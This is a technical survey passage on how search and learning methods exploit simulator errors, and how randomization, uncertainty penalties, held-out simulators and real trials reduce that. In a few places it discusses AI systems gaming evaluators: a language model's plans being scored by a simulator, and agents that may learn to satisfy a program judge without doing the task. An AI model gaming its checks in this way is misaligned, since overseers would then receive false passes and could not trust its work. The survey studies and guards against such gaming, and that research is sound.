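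One experiment suggests that a model can do well against a simulator without understanding it. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes a language model that wrote plans for a simulator to score. The researchers later showed the model 441 pairs of its plans, each with one that had scored well and one that had not, and it couldn't reliably tell which the simulator would score higher. They take this as evidence that the model had not simply been exploiting the kinds of plans the simulator favors.

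The result is evidence against deliberate exploitation, but weaker evidence against exploitation by selection. Sims's creatures swam using false energy from errors in Euler's method, though they had no model of that method, because evolution kept whatever swam fast. Training can likewise reinforce plans that benefit from an error, even if the model couldn't identify them.

### What nobody has measured

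CriticHack measures how training a robot policy amplifies a judge's errors. In their survey, Li and colleagues write that this effect "has not been measured systematically in program search", where an agent repeatedly rewrites a program until a judge accepts it. They also found no study of how many accepted changes later fail an independent check.

Existing technology is enough to test whether agents exploit the judge that checks their programs. Researchers could save every version the judge accepted, have people or a stricter check judge those versions again, and see whether the share of false passes grows with the number of revisions. A growing share would not prove exploitation by itself, because later passes are more often false even when agents get no feedback on why earlier attempts failed. The experiment would therefore need a comparison group that makes the same number of attempts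 at the same tasks without this feedback. If the agents with feedback produced more false passes, the difference would show how much they had learned to satisfy the judge instead of doing the task. Running both groups' accepted programs on a real robot would similarly show how much they had learned to exploit errors in the simulated physics.

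## What can be changed in the simulation so that its errors pay less?

Developers can reduce what an optimizer gains from a simulator's errors, even though they can't remove them all. They can vary the simulator between trials, lower the scores of plans that rely on doubtful predictions, collect data where the simulator is least accurate, or test the winning plan in a simulator that the search never used. Each method has worked in experiments, but none reliably catches an effect that every version of the simulator leaves out, and the more cautious methods also reject some good plans.

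### Matching the real robot's noise

Jakobi and colleagues evolved controllers for the Khepera robot under three levels of simulated noise: none, the amount they had measured on the real sensors and motors, and twice that amount. The robot had to avoid obstacles in one task and drive towards a lamp in the other. The researchers ran evolution five times for each combination of task and noise level, copied the 30 resulting controllers to the robot, and scored each out of ten on how closely its real behaviour matched the simulation.

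| Simulated noise | Obstacle avoidance | Light seeking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The marks are subjective and ranged from 2 to 10 for individual controllers, but the measured amount of noise gave the best results on both tasks.

One controller that evolved in a simulator without noise always turned by exactly 90 degrees and circled the arena indefinitely. It was blind on one side, but this did no harm as long as every turn was exact. The real Khepera never turns by the same angle twice, so it strayed from the circuit and hit things. Even a little noise in the simulator would have made this strategy fail there too.

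Evolution also exploited noise when the simulator had too much of it. One light-seeking controller used two sensors, each driving the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp directly, both readings were just below the level needed to drive it forward. In the simulator, the doubled noise regularly pushed them over that level, and the robot moved forward. The real robot jittered from side to side, approached the lamp very slowly and sometimes backed into the wall behind it.

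The pattern of the noise matters as well as the amount. Simulators often give each sensor independent errors, but Meeden (1998), in *Bridging The Gap Between Robot Simulations And Reality*, found that some groups of real sensors err together. Controllers transferred better when her simulator included these shared errors. Adding noise doesn't always help, though. In the Habitat study, every amount of added movement noise made the test simulator a worse predictor of real scores.

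### Changing the details between trials

The light seeker could rely on the doubled noise because every trial had it. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, concluded that a simulator should vary between trials. If some trials are noisy and others quiet, a controller that needs the noise fails in the quiet ones.

He used this idea to build deliberately crude simulators, which he called minimal simulations. The developer lists the few interactions that the task requires, such as how the wheels respond to commands, and models them roughly. These interactions vary slightly between trials, by about as much as the model might be wrong. Everything else in the simulator, including details that the developer made up to keep the program running, varies so widely that no controller that relies on it can score well every time.

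In Jakobi's first experiment, a Khepera robot had to drive down a corridor, notice which side a light shone from, and turn to that side at a T-junction. His simulator was about 300 lines of code and contained no junction. When the robot reached the end of the first corridor, the simulator rotated it by 90 degrees and put it in the middle of a second corridor. The robot then correctly had a wall in front and open space on both sides, but it also had a wall behind it, where the real maze has the corridor it came from. Jakobi therefore made the sensor readings from the wall behind the robot high in some trials, low in others and random in the rest.

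Evolution took about four hours of computing instead of 17 months of trials on a real robot. One evolved controller then turned correctly in all 60 real trials. Twenty of those trials were in a corridor 11 cm wide, narrower than any in the simulator.

In the second experiment, a robot with a camera had to approach a white triangle and ignore a white square while overhead lamps flashed at different rates. That lighting would have been very hard to model accurately. On a brightness scale from 0 to 15, Jakobi specified only that the white shapes gave readings of 14 or 15 and the black walls anything from 0 to 13, and he varied how the readings behaved within those ranges from trial to trial. The resulting controller succeeded in 195 of 200 real trials. Controllers that his colleagues had evolved on the robot itself were about 80% reliable in steadier light and failed completely under the flashing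 lamps. They used a different type of neural network, so the simulator may not account for the whole difference.

Jakobi first tried that older type of network, but evolution in the varied simulator repeatedly failed to produce a reliable controller. A developer can therefore add so much variation that the optimizer finds nothing that works. Adding too little is easier to miss, because a developer varies only the details known to be doubtful. If Jakobi had forgotten that he had invented the wall behind the robot, he would have left it in place.

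### Randomizing the physics

Roboticists now call a similar approach domain randomization. The simulator draws masses, friction, delays and other physical constants at random from chosen ranges, and the optimizer searches for a policy that does well on average over many draws.

Muratore and colleagues tested training with randomized constants on two real devices, a tilting plate that has to keep a ball at its centre and a cart that has to balance a pole. They first trained policies with the manufacturer's constants and no randomization, using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. These policies solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real devices they failed in 38 of 40 trials with the ball and in all 10 with the pole. Policies trained with randomized constants mostly succeeded on both devices, without further training on real data. The third pass of program development in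 *Agentic RSR* was a recent version of this method.

In the building example, randomization helps only if enough of the random maps have the storeroom door locked. Randomizing the door's width would change nothing, because no width corresponds to a lock. Suppose a share p of the maps have the door locked, and a stranded robot counts as a route of 1,000 m. The storeroom route then averages 45 + 955p metres, compared with 120 m for the main corridor. If 5% of the maps have the lock, the storeroom route averages 93 m, and a planner that fixes its route in advance still chooses it. The planner switches to the corridor once the share passes about 8%.

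If the door is open, this caution makes the robot travel 75 m further than necessary on every trip. A policy that can see the lock and turn back would lose less, and randomization can teach a policy to do this.

Developers can also train for the hardest randomly drawn conditions instead of the average. EPOpt, one of the two randomized methods that Muratore and colleagues tested, does this. In their simulated tests, it performed somewhat worse under ordinary conditions but better under difficult ones, such as low friction.

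### Checking against fresh settings

A policy trained on only a few random settings can overfit to them. Suppose a robot has to push a box across a floor that is equally likely to be slippery or rough.

| Policy | Slippery floor | Rough floor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle push | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Medium push | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Hard push | 0 | 10 | 5 |

If the simulator draws one floor, the best policy for that floor always scores 10, although no policy scores more than 6 on average. The simulation optimization bias, E[max Ĵ] − max J, is therefore 4 points. It falls to 2 points with two random floors and to about 0.5 with ten.

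Nobody can calculate this bias directly for a real training problem, because that would require knowing the best policy over all possible settings. SPOTA, an algorithm by Muratore and colleagues, estimates a related quantity and uses it to determine when to stop training.

1. It draws some simulator settings and trains a candidate policy on them.
2. It draws fresh settings and trains a reference policy on those, starting from the candidate. It repeats this several times.
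3. It runs the candidate and each reference policy on that reference's settings, with the same starting states and sensor noise, and records how far the candidate falls behind.
4. It calculates an upper confidence limit on the average shortfall. If the limit is below a chosen threshold, the algorithm keeps the candidate. Otherwise it draws more settings and starts again.

Suppose the candidate is the gentle push. Its true shortfall is 1 point, since it averages 5 and the medium push averages 6. On one fresh floor, a reference policy beats it by 0 or 10 points with equal probability, so the estimated shortfall averages 5. On average, the estimate is too high by 4 points, which equals the simulation optimization bias. Muratore and colleagues prove that this equality holds in general if the optimizer always finds the best policy for the settings it is given. A small estimate then means, on average,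 that the true shortfall and the bias are both small.

In practice, optimizers often miss the best policy. A reference policy may do worse than the candidate even on the settings the reference was trained on. SPOTA then searches for a better reference and, if it finds none, records a shortfall of zero. An optimizer that fails to find good reference policies can therefore make a poor candidate look safe. The method also takes a lot of computation, because every round trains all the reference policies as well as the candidate.

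SPOTA's policies mostly worked on both real devices, but so did those from EPOpt, which has no such stopping rule. The experiments are therefore better evidence for randomizing the simulator's settings than for the stopping rule.

### Penalizing predictions that may be wrong

When the simulator is a world model, developers can fit several models to the same recordings. These models usually agree where there are many recordings and can differ widely elsewhere. If a policy has to do well in all of them, as in the work of Kurutach and colleagues, it can't easily exploit an error that only one model makes.

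Disagreement can also serve as a warning. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the model may be wrong:

penalized reward = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

Here u(s, a) estimates the model's error when the policy takes action a in state s, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. MOPO is for offline training, in which the optimizer has only a fixed set of recordings.

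If the error estimate u is never too low and the penalty weight λ is large enough, a policy's penalized score is never higher than its true value. An optimizer that raises the penalized score therefore raises a guaranteed minimum for the true value. For rewards between 0 and 1, with error measured as δ was in the simulation lemma, λ = h − 1 is large enough, where h is the effective horizon. The penalty therefore grows with the horizon, and at h = 100 an estimated error of 0.01 takes 0.99 off a reward of at most 1.

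Such a heavy penalty would rule out most useful plans, so Yu and colleagues leave λ for the user to choose. They also had no error estimate that met their own condition, so for u they used the largest standard deviation that any model in their ensemble predicted for the next state. The penalty is therefore small when every model predicts the wrong next state with low uncertainty.

The theory also limits what the caution can cost. For every policy π,

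true value of the chosen policy ≥ true value of π − 2λ · ε(π)

where ε(π) is the total of u that π is expected to meet in the simulator, with later steps discounted. The chosen policy is therefore nearly as good as any policy that stays where the model is accurate. This normally includes the policy that produced the recordings. The formula promises little about a better policy that the recordings never came near.

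Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, use a cut-off in place of a gradual penalty. They train four models and measure the largest distance between any two of their predictions:

disagreement(s, a) = max over i, j of ‖fᵢ(s, a) − fⱼ(s, a)‖

If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the simulator moves the robot into a halt state, where it stays for the rest of the rollout and receives a reward of −κ at every step. κ must be large enough to make halting worse than continuing. If the robot received −1 for energy use at each ordinary step and 0 in the halt state, the optimizer would learn to send it straight into the halt state.

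Both teams tested their methods on D4RL, a collection of recordings of simulated robots. A score of 0 matches random actions and 100 matches an expert. The table gives averages over four sets of recordings for each robot. The method without a penalty comes from Janner and colleagues, and MOPO builds on it.

| Simulated robot | No penalty | MOPO | MOReL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah (two legs) | 29.0 | 48.5 | 40.3 |
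| Hopper (one leg) | 28.8 | 32.7 | 87.8 |
| Walker (two legs) | 12.8 | 28.8 | 65.1 |

MOPO beat the version without a penalty on 11 of the 12 datasets. MOReL did much better than MOPO on the hopper and the walker, but it also used a different algorithm to train its policies, so the table can't show whether the halt state caused the improvement. All these tests used physics engines in place of the real world.

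Kidambi and colleagues also trained policies in a learned model with no safeguard. Performance in the actual task rose at first, but on three of four robots it often fell sharply after a few hundred rounds of improvement. With the halt state, performance rose almost steadily, and the score in the pessimistic simulator never went far above the true score.

A policy trained with pessimism can still go beyond the behaviour in the recordings. Yu and colleagues took recordings of a half-cheetah learning to run, changed the reward so that it had to jump as well, and trained a policy on the relabelled data. The best recorded run scored 1,809 under the new reward. The policy trained with MOPO's penalty scored 4,017, and the one trained without it scored 2,971.

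On one set of hopper recordings, half of which came from a fully trained policy, MOPO scored 24, while MOPO without its penalty scored 56 and simple imitation of the recordings scored 112. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) says that MOPO often fails to reach expert performance even when the recordings contain it. MOReL scored 109 on the same hopper recordings, so a pessimistic method can avoid such a low score.

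Later researchers have mostly kept the idea and changed its components. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that Yu and colleagues tried only one measure of uncertainty, and that another team put several alternatives into MOPO in 2022. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines MOPO's penalty with PPO and a learned model of a robot. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cuts rollouts short in unreliable regions and shows mathematically that this is equivalent to a form of MOReL's halt state. According to the overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), methods that learn a model from fixed recordings still often rely on pessimism or uncertainty penalties.

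Developers who know where a hand-written simulator is poor can steer the optimizer away from those regions. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave and colleagues used a simulator to train a controller for the magnetic coils of a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. They used rewards and early stopping of simulated runs to keep the controller away from conditions that the simulator modelled poorly, and then ran it on a real tokamak. This approach doesn't depend on models disagreeing, but it covers only the weaknesses that the developers know about.

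### Training the simulator against the planner

Penalties keep the planner away from a simulator's errors but leave the errors in place. Dann and colleagues instead use an adversary to find the errors and then train the simulator to remove them. They describe this as a game between two players. One player chooses a policy π to make the gap

|simulated score of π − true value of π|

as large as possible, and the other adjusts the simulator to make the largest gap as small as possible.

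Searching all policies for the largest gap directly is usually too expensive. Dann and colleagues prove that the gap can't exceed γ · L times the most one-step error that any policy could accumulate on the real system. One-step error is the distance between the predicted and the real next state, and L limits how much the predicted value can change between nearby states. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore look for the simulator's weak points if its reward is the simulator's error. (Near a wall or a ledge, two positions a centimetre apart can have very different values. L is then large and the bound says little.)

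The algorithm runs this error-seeking policy on the real system and adds the results to its data. A critic, a network trained to tell real next states from predicted ones, estimates where the simulator's errors are largest. The algorithm then trains the simulator to make predictions that the critic can't tell from real next states, and repeats the cycle.

In a small demonstration, an agent had to cross a room through a narrow gap where a strong wind pushed it downwards. The first recordings came from random movement, which rarely reached the gap, so the simulator got the wind wrong there. The critic identified that region, the next rounds collected data in it, and the final simulator predicted the wind well.

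Dann and colleagues then tried five simulated systems, including the half-cheetah and the hopper. In the regions with the most difficult physics, such as ground contact, a simulator trained in the usual way had prediction errors 1.55 to 2.20 times as large as the new method's. On a pendulum, the new method raised the average error over all regions from 0.055 to 0.076 but cut the error in the difficult regions by more than half. However, the usual simulator trained only on the initial data, which by design had few examples from the difficult regions, while the new method collected more data there. So the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the game and how much from the extra data.

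A second test is fairer, because both methods had a million steps in the actual task. The comparison method collected its data with a policy aimed at earning reward and fitted its simulator in the usual way. Dann and colleagues then trained new policies entirely inside each finished simulator, with no penalty for uncertainty. Policies trained in the new method's simulator did nearly as well as possible in all four tasks, while those trained in the other simulator failed in three.

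The actual tasks ran in physics engines, where a million steps take little time and no hardware can break. A real robot taking ten steps a second would need about 28 hours to complete a million steps, and it would spend much of that time in situations where its behaviour was hardest to predict.

The game counts errors in either direction, so it could in principle correct the phantom wall as well as the missing lock. A penalty for uncertainty can't do that. But the error-seeking policy has to find the glass passage first, and Dann and colleagues note that their guarantee fails if the data don't cover the states that an exploiting policy would visit. The method also has to give difficult cases extra weight, but not too much. On the hopper, the error in the difficult regions was 0.077 with the extra weight capped at a factor of 3, 0.119 with a cap of 10, and 0.140 with ordinary training.

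### Testing in a second simulator

Testing the winning plan in a held-out simulator does not change the search. For example, roboticists have trained policies in the physics engine DART and tested them in MuJoCo, which calculates contact forces differently. A walking policy that depends on a quirk in DART's contact forces will probably stumble in MuJoCo.

The second score's usefulness depends on how much error the two simulators share. In the earlier example with an error spread of 1, the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans had an average score of 4.58 but an average true value of only 2.29. Suppose a second simulator is equally accurate.

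| Share of the error variance common to both | Winner's score in the second simulator | Overstatement that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.29 | 0 |
| Half | 3.44 | 1.15 |
| 90% | 4.35 | 2.06 |

If the two simulators share half of their error variance, the plan's score drops by 1.15 points when it moves to the second simulator. A developer who takes this drop as the full correction still overestimates the plan by another 1.15 points. If they share 90%, the score hardly drops, so the test looks reassuring even though it has exposed very little of the overestimate.

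The second simulator should come from different people, data and methods where possible, so that it is less likely to share the first one's errors. A copy of the first one with new random settings still uses the same equations. DART and MuJoCo have different code, but developers usually give both the same description of the robot, with the same masses and rigid limbs. If a real leg bends, neither simulator will show it. Verma and colleagues' two copies of a robot station shared an error in the same way.

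### Errors that every version shares

Muratore and colleagues found such an error on the real cart. All their policies, including those trained with randomization, lost more performance there than on the ball-balancing plate. They suspect the badly worn plastic gear that drives the cart along its rail. Their simulator could vary the gear's radius but not its wear. SPOTA's confidence limit can't account for such wear, because the limit assumes that the real system lies within the range of random settings.

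Ensembles have the same weakness. If ten planners copy their maps from one old floor plan, all ten maps show the storeroom door as open, so a penalty based on disagreement is zero at the door where the robot gets stuck.

The models in an ensemble can all make the same mistake even when the cause is a shortage of data. The grip described earlier really works half the time but succeeded in all five of its recorded attempts. A common way to make the models differ is to train each one on a random resample of the recordings. Every resample of five successes contains only successes, so models that count outcomes would all predict that the grip never fails. A penalty based on the number of recordings would catch this case, because five attempts are few whatever their outcome.

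Caution does most harm when the best plan lies in unfamiliar territory. Kidambi and colleagues give a limit on how much MOReL can lose this way. For rewards between −1 and 1, the limit is 2h · γ^T, where h is the effective horizon, γ is the discount factor, and T is the step at which the best policy first does something the models can't reliably predict. (Because T can vary between runs, the full formula averages γ^T.) With an effective horizon of 100, total scores range from −100 to 100. The limit is then 121 points if the best policy enters unfamiliar territory at step 50, and 1.3 points if it does so at step 500.

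A better method can't always avoid this loss. Kidambi and colleagues prove that in some problems, every method that uses only the recordings must lose nearly as much as their bound for MOReL allows, because the recordings don't contain the information needed to find the best policy.

Learning the simulator from better recordings helps. When Kidambi and colleagues trained MOReL on a million steps of random movement, its hopper policy scored 2,354. When they used a million steps from a partly trained policy instead, the hopper policy scored 3,642, and the scores for the other three robots more than doubled.

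## How many real trials are needed, and which plans should get them?

If the winning plan works only because of a simulator error, one or two real trials will usually reveal it. But showing that a plan fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 trials without a failure. Either way, the trials have to go to the plans the search selected, because a simulator can predict the results of ordinary plans well and still be badly wrong about the winner.

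In the earlier example, a rare bug adds 20 to a plan's score. Real trials of 1,000 randomly chosen plans would probably miss it. But after a search through 100,000 candidates, a single real trial of the top-scoring plan would show a true value of about 1.5, where the simulator predicted more than 21.

*Crossing the Reality Gap* shows the same thing on hardware. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux used a four-legged robot whose gait depended on only two numbers, so they could try gaits across the whole range, with 5,500 trials each on the robot and in simulation. The score was the distance covered in ten seconds. The simulator had four separate regions of high-scoring gaits, but the real robot had only one important one. In part of that region, the simulated scores matched the real ones well. Elsewhere, some of the gaits with high simulated scores hardly worked on the real robot.

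The researchers ran the search in simulation ten times and tested each winner on the robot. The winners averaged 1,294 mm in simulation, with a standard deviation of 55 mm, and 411 mm on the robot, with a standard deviation of 425 mm. They performed about equally well in simulation but very differently on the robot, so a developer who tried only one might have happened to pick a good one.

### What a run of clean trials shows

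If a plan fails with probability p on each independent trial, it gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | The failure rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

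If one trial fails, a developer needs many more trials, 473 in total, to show a failure rate below 1%. Most robotics studies run 20 to 40, according to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025). Even if every trial succeeds, the failure rate could still be as high as 14% after 20 trials or 7% after 40.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, but ten runs in one afternoon may share a battery, a floor and lighting. It also assumes that someone notices every failure. Li and colleagues report that the best of thirteen vision-language detectors had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of only 0.77 on FailBench, a test of judging robot manipulation. If a judge notices 77% of failures, ten trials with no observed failures allow a failure rate of up to 34% instead of 26%.

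Real trials can also produce a winner's curse. Suppose twenty plans each fail 20% of the time, and a developer gives each one ten trials and keeps any plan that never fails. The developer has a 90% chance of keeping at least one. The developer therefore has to choose the plan first and then judge it only on new trials.

### The share of accepted plans that fail

Repeated trials of one plan measure how reliable that plan is. A developer who wants to know how much a pass in the simulator is worth needs to try many different plans that passed. Nehme, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *RoboBuilder*, write the relevant quantity as

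Pr[Y = 0 | V = 1],

where V = 1 means that the simulator accepted the plan and Y = 0 means that the plan failed in reality. This is the share of accepted plans that fail. People easily confuse it with the false-positive rate, Pr[V = 1 | Y = 0], which is the share of bad plans that the simulator accepts.

The two can be very different. Suppose a simulator accepts 90% of good plans and 5% of bad ones, and the planner submits 10,000 plans.

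| Good plans submitted | Good plans accepted | Bad plans accepted | Share of accepted plans that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 33% |
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 85% |

The false-positive rate is 5% in every row, but most passes are false when good plans are rare, as with the agent that built its own success check. An optimizer makes this worse by raising the false-positive rate, since it looks for any plan that passes.

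To estimate the share, a developer draws a random sample from the accepted plans, tries each one for real and counts the failures. The sample has to be random because engineers who choose the plans themselves will probably pick ones that look sensible. If the developer will use only the top-scoring plan, the sample should consist of the top-scoring plans from separate searches, like the ten gaits above.

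Nehme and colleagues asked AI coding agents to design small robots from toy-brick parts, motors and a 3D-printed part, to cross obstacles such as a wall, a gap or a rope. People then built every design that passed in simulation, rather than a sample. Building, repairing and testing 135 robots took an estimated 240 hours. When the simulator was based on public data about the parts, all 15 designs that passed failed on the real course. Those 15 failures are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that at least 82% of such designs would fail.

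After an agent corrected the simulator using measurements and videos, 57 of 86 new accepted designs crossed the real course in at least one of up to three tries. The other 34% failed (95% interval about 25% to 44%). The failure rate rose from 23% on the easiest courses to 58% on the hardest. The table implies a rise like this, because good designs are rarer on hard courses, but the simulated physics may also be less accurate there.

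### Learning which plans will transfer

A few real trials can show where a simulator is reliable, as well as test a finished plan. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux used about ten robot tests per search for this purpose, in a method they call the transferability approach.

1. The search keeps a population of 40 gaits and improves it in simulation for 200 generations.
2. Every 20 generations, the robot tries the gait that differs most from the others. The researchers record how far its real path departs from the simulated one.
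3. An interpolation formula uses these results to predict the mismatch for every other gait from three features of its simulated run: the distance covered, the average height of the body and the final heading.
4. The search looks for gaits that have both a high simulated score and a low predicted mismatch. At the end, the researchers take the fastest gait above a chosen level of predicted transferability.

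Ten tests are far too few to learn how a legged robot moves, but they may be enough to learn a rough warning sign of a bad gait. For example, simulated robots often bounce unrealistically high when they hit the ground, so limiting the body's height would exclude many bad gaits.

The gaits from this method scored about the same in simulation as in reality, and they also went further on the real robot than gaits from any of the alternatives. The alternatives included direct optimization on the robot with 20 trials, and a search in simulation followed by ten steps of adjustment on the robot. The method did not find the best gait, which covers about 1,500 mm, because it gave up some speed for predictability. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013) reports that the approach also worked with a small wheeled robot in a T-shaped maze.

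Ten tests cover a good part of the possibilities when a plan has only two adjustable numbers, but a plan with hundreds allows far more gaits unlike any the robot has tried. The predicted mismatch is also a learned score, so a long enough search can find plans for which it is wrong. For both reasons, the chosen gait still needs its own trials on the robot.

### Combining many simulated runs with a few real ones

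SureSim, the method of Badithela and colleagues, estimates a finished policy's average real score. The developer picks n situations at random, runs the policy in each one both on the robot and in the simulator, and then adds N further situations in the simulator alone. The estimate is

average of (real − simulated) over the n pairs + average simulated score over all n + N situations.

Suppose the policy averages 0.50 on the robot and 0.60 in the simulator over 60 pairs, and 0.58 over all 760 simulated situations. The simulator overestimates the score by 0.10 on the pairs, so the method subtracts 0.10 from 0.58 and estimates a real average of 0.48. It also gives a confidence interval that is valid for small samples, however biased the simulator is.

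Once N is large, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the pairs. If real and simulated scores have the same spread and a correlation of ρ, the variance of their difference is 2(1 − ρ) times the variance of the real scores. Simulation then helps only if ρ is above 0.5, and at ρ = 0 it doubles the variance.

Badithela and colleagues tested this on a robot arm that picked up objects, mostly toy kitchen items. One policy had learned only from demonstrations with a tomato. Its simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.72, and adding 700 simulated objects to 60 paired ones cut the interval's width from 0.187 to 0.16. SureSim needed over 25% fewer real trials to reach that width than real testing alone would have. For a second policy, with a correlation of 0.59, the saving was just over 20%.

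The researchers then left out one of the second policy's four starting positions. The correlation fell to about −0.05, and simulation no longer helped at all. The simulator had correctly predicted that this position was harder than the other three, but it could not predict the smaller differences among those three.

No number of simulated runs can replace real ones for rare failures, because only the paired trials can reveal a kind of failure that the simulator omits. Even if 60 pairs agree perfectly, the policy could still fail in 5% of the situations where the simulator predicts success. The correction also applies only to the policy that was tested. If a developer retrains that policy in the simulator, it may learn to exploit an error that made no difference before, so the developer needs new pairs.

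### Correcting the simulator from real trials

In *SimEX* (Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent corrects the simulator, which SureSim leaves unchanged. The agent first practises in simulation on tasks it invents, building up a library of robot functions. It then gets five trials on the real robot for each task, about ten minutes in all. After each trial, it replays the same program in the simulator and adjusts the simulator until the replay shows the same relevant behaviour. It then writes several possible repairs to the program, tests them in the corrected simulator and chooses what to try on the robot next.

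The researchers then froze the library and ran ten new trials per task. The robot succeeded in all ten trials of putting plates into a box, eight of folding a towel and eight of scanning barcodes, for a total of 26 out of 30. The best competing method succeeded in 3 out of 30. In a separate barcode test that used a second simulator in place of the robot, success fell from 85% to 58% when the agent had to choose repairs without first trying them in simulation. The results are impressive for ten minutes of robot time, though ten successes in ten trials with plates are still consistent with a true failure rate as high as 26%.

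Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality*, drop the aim of making the simulator realistic. They adjust its settings θ to raise the real score of the policy that training in the simulator produces:

choose θ to maximize J_real(π_θ), where π_θ is the policy that maximizes J_sim under θ.

The method calculates how a small change in each simulator setting would change the trained policy, and combines that with real data on which policy changes raise the score. In one test, a simulated quadcopter had to hover at a target, and the simulator initially set its mass to half the correct value. The method reached nearly the best possible score, but the mass it settled on was still wrong.

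A wrong mass does no harm if the resulting policy flies well, but it could if somebody later used the same simulator to check a different plan, such as carrying a load. The evidence is also limited, because the "real" quadcopter was another copy of the simulator and the learning curves run to about 300,000 rounds of adjustment. A method that needs anything like that much real data does not yet reduce the number of real trials.

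### Why one round of correction isn't enough

When the parcel robot gets stuck at the storeroom door, somebody adds the lock to the map and the planner searches again. If the map omits twenty locks, each on a route that looks shorter than the main corridor, the robot may get stuck twenty times before the planner chooses the corridor. The old trials remain valid for the routes the robot tried, but they don't show whether the next route is open. For the same reason, Sommer and Schilling's planner RP1 needed a new test after each round of retraining.

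Correcting a simulator once may do little to make the next round of accepted designs more reliable. In Nehme and colleagues' study, 18 of 67 accepted designs on the two easier levels failed on the real course. The agents watched videos of the failures, could make a small change to their own copies of the simulator, and redesigned the robots. Of the 17 redesigns that passed in simulation, 13 (76%) crossed the real course, about the same rate as in the first round. The redesigns raised the overall share of designs that worked from 73% to 93%.

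But 4 of the 17 accepted redesigns failed (24%, compared with 27% in the first round). Passing the corrected simulator was therefore about as reliable a sign of real success as passing the original, and most of the improvement could have come from having a second attempt. The comparison is slightly biased against the corrections, since the redesigns faced only courses where a design had already failed. Nehme and colleagues say they did not isolate how much the corrections contributed.

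Their procedure accepted a change to the simulator only if the failed design then failed in simulation too. Corrections like this can add a missing lock but will never remove a phantom wall. To find plans that the simulator wrongly rejects, a developer has to spend some real trials on rejected plans. Two of the robots in the study, each designed to cross all ten obstacles, crossed five in simulation and six in reality, so the simulator had rejected at least one crossing by each that worked. (Part of the reason may be that a pass in simulation required success from three slightly different starts, while the real test required only one success.)

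### Plans that nobody can try in full

Some plans are too dangerous, expensive or permanent for a full trial. Li and colleagues note that a model of the equipment can replace a real run where people aren't allowed to experiment on it. But a developer can often still try part of the plan, or a less damaging version of it.

One way is to test the stages separately. Suppose a plan has ten stages, and each passes all 30 of its own trials. If the stages fail independently, and each is as reliable within the plan as it was alone, the plan's failure rate is below 9.5% with 95% confidence, the same bound as for 30 successful runs of the whole plan. But stages are often less reliable in sequence, because each one starts from whatever state the last one left. Ng and colleagues' endoscope controller, which joined two separately recorded skills, failed on every attempt.

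Those attempts were also reversible trials, since an emergency stop ended each one. A stop, a tether or a limit on force lets people try a plan that might otherwise break something, but it also cuts the trial short. The endoscope lunged almost at once, so the attempts provided very little information about the rest of the procedure. An operator can also change the settings on one machine and restore them the next day, but won't see damage that takes a month to appear.

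Scaled-down trials change the physics, so they can miss failures. If an engineer builds a crane at a tenth of its full size from the same material, the model weighs a thousandth as much, but its beams have a hundredth of the cross-section. The stress from its own weight is then only a tenth as large, so a design that would collapse under its own weight at full size can stand up as a model. The engineer can hang extra weights on the model to correct this, but can only correct for known effects. Running a robot at half speed can also hide failures, because its moving parts carry a quarter of the energy and may never slip or shake loose as they might at full speed.

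If developers try only the plans that are safe enough to try, they also get a biased estimate of the share that fail. Suppose a simulator accepts 80 mild plans, of which 5% would fail, and 20 extreme ones, of which half would fail. In total, 14% of the accepted plans would fail, but developers who tried only the mild ones would estimate 5%.

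## Would proving a plan safe in a world model avoid the problem?

A mathematical proof can show that a plan is safe in every situation a model allows, which no number of simulated runs can do. But the proof applies only to the model, so an optimizer that searches for provably safe plans can still find one whose proof depends on an error in the model. Proof would prevent this only if the outcomes the model allows always included what really happens. Engineers can come close to meeting this condition for some software and simple machines, but it is much harder for plans that involve people, living things or soft objects.

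### A world model, a specification and a verifier

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose that powerful AI systems should come with a quantitative safety guarantee. Their approach uses a world model, which describes how the AI's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that a plan meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The paper uses "world model" for both hand-written and learned models.

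The AI that writes the plan can remain a black box and use any search method, as long as it delivers a proof with the plan. Finding a proof can be very hard, but a few hundred lines of human-written code can check one.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety they would provide. For world models, a trained black-box simulator is at level 1, a model that human experts have fully audited is at level 3, and one proved consistent with the laws of physics is at level 4. Verifiers are ranked from 0 to 10. Tests with domain randomization reach only level 3, and Dalrymple and colleagues want at least level 8, where the verifier can calculate how much it has not yet covered.

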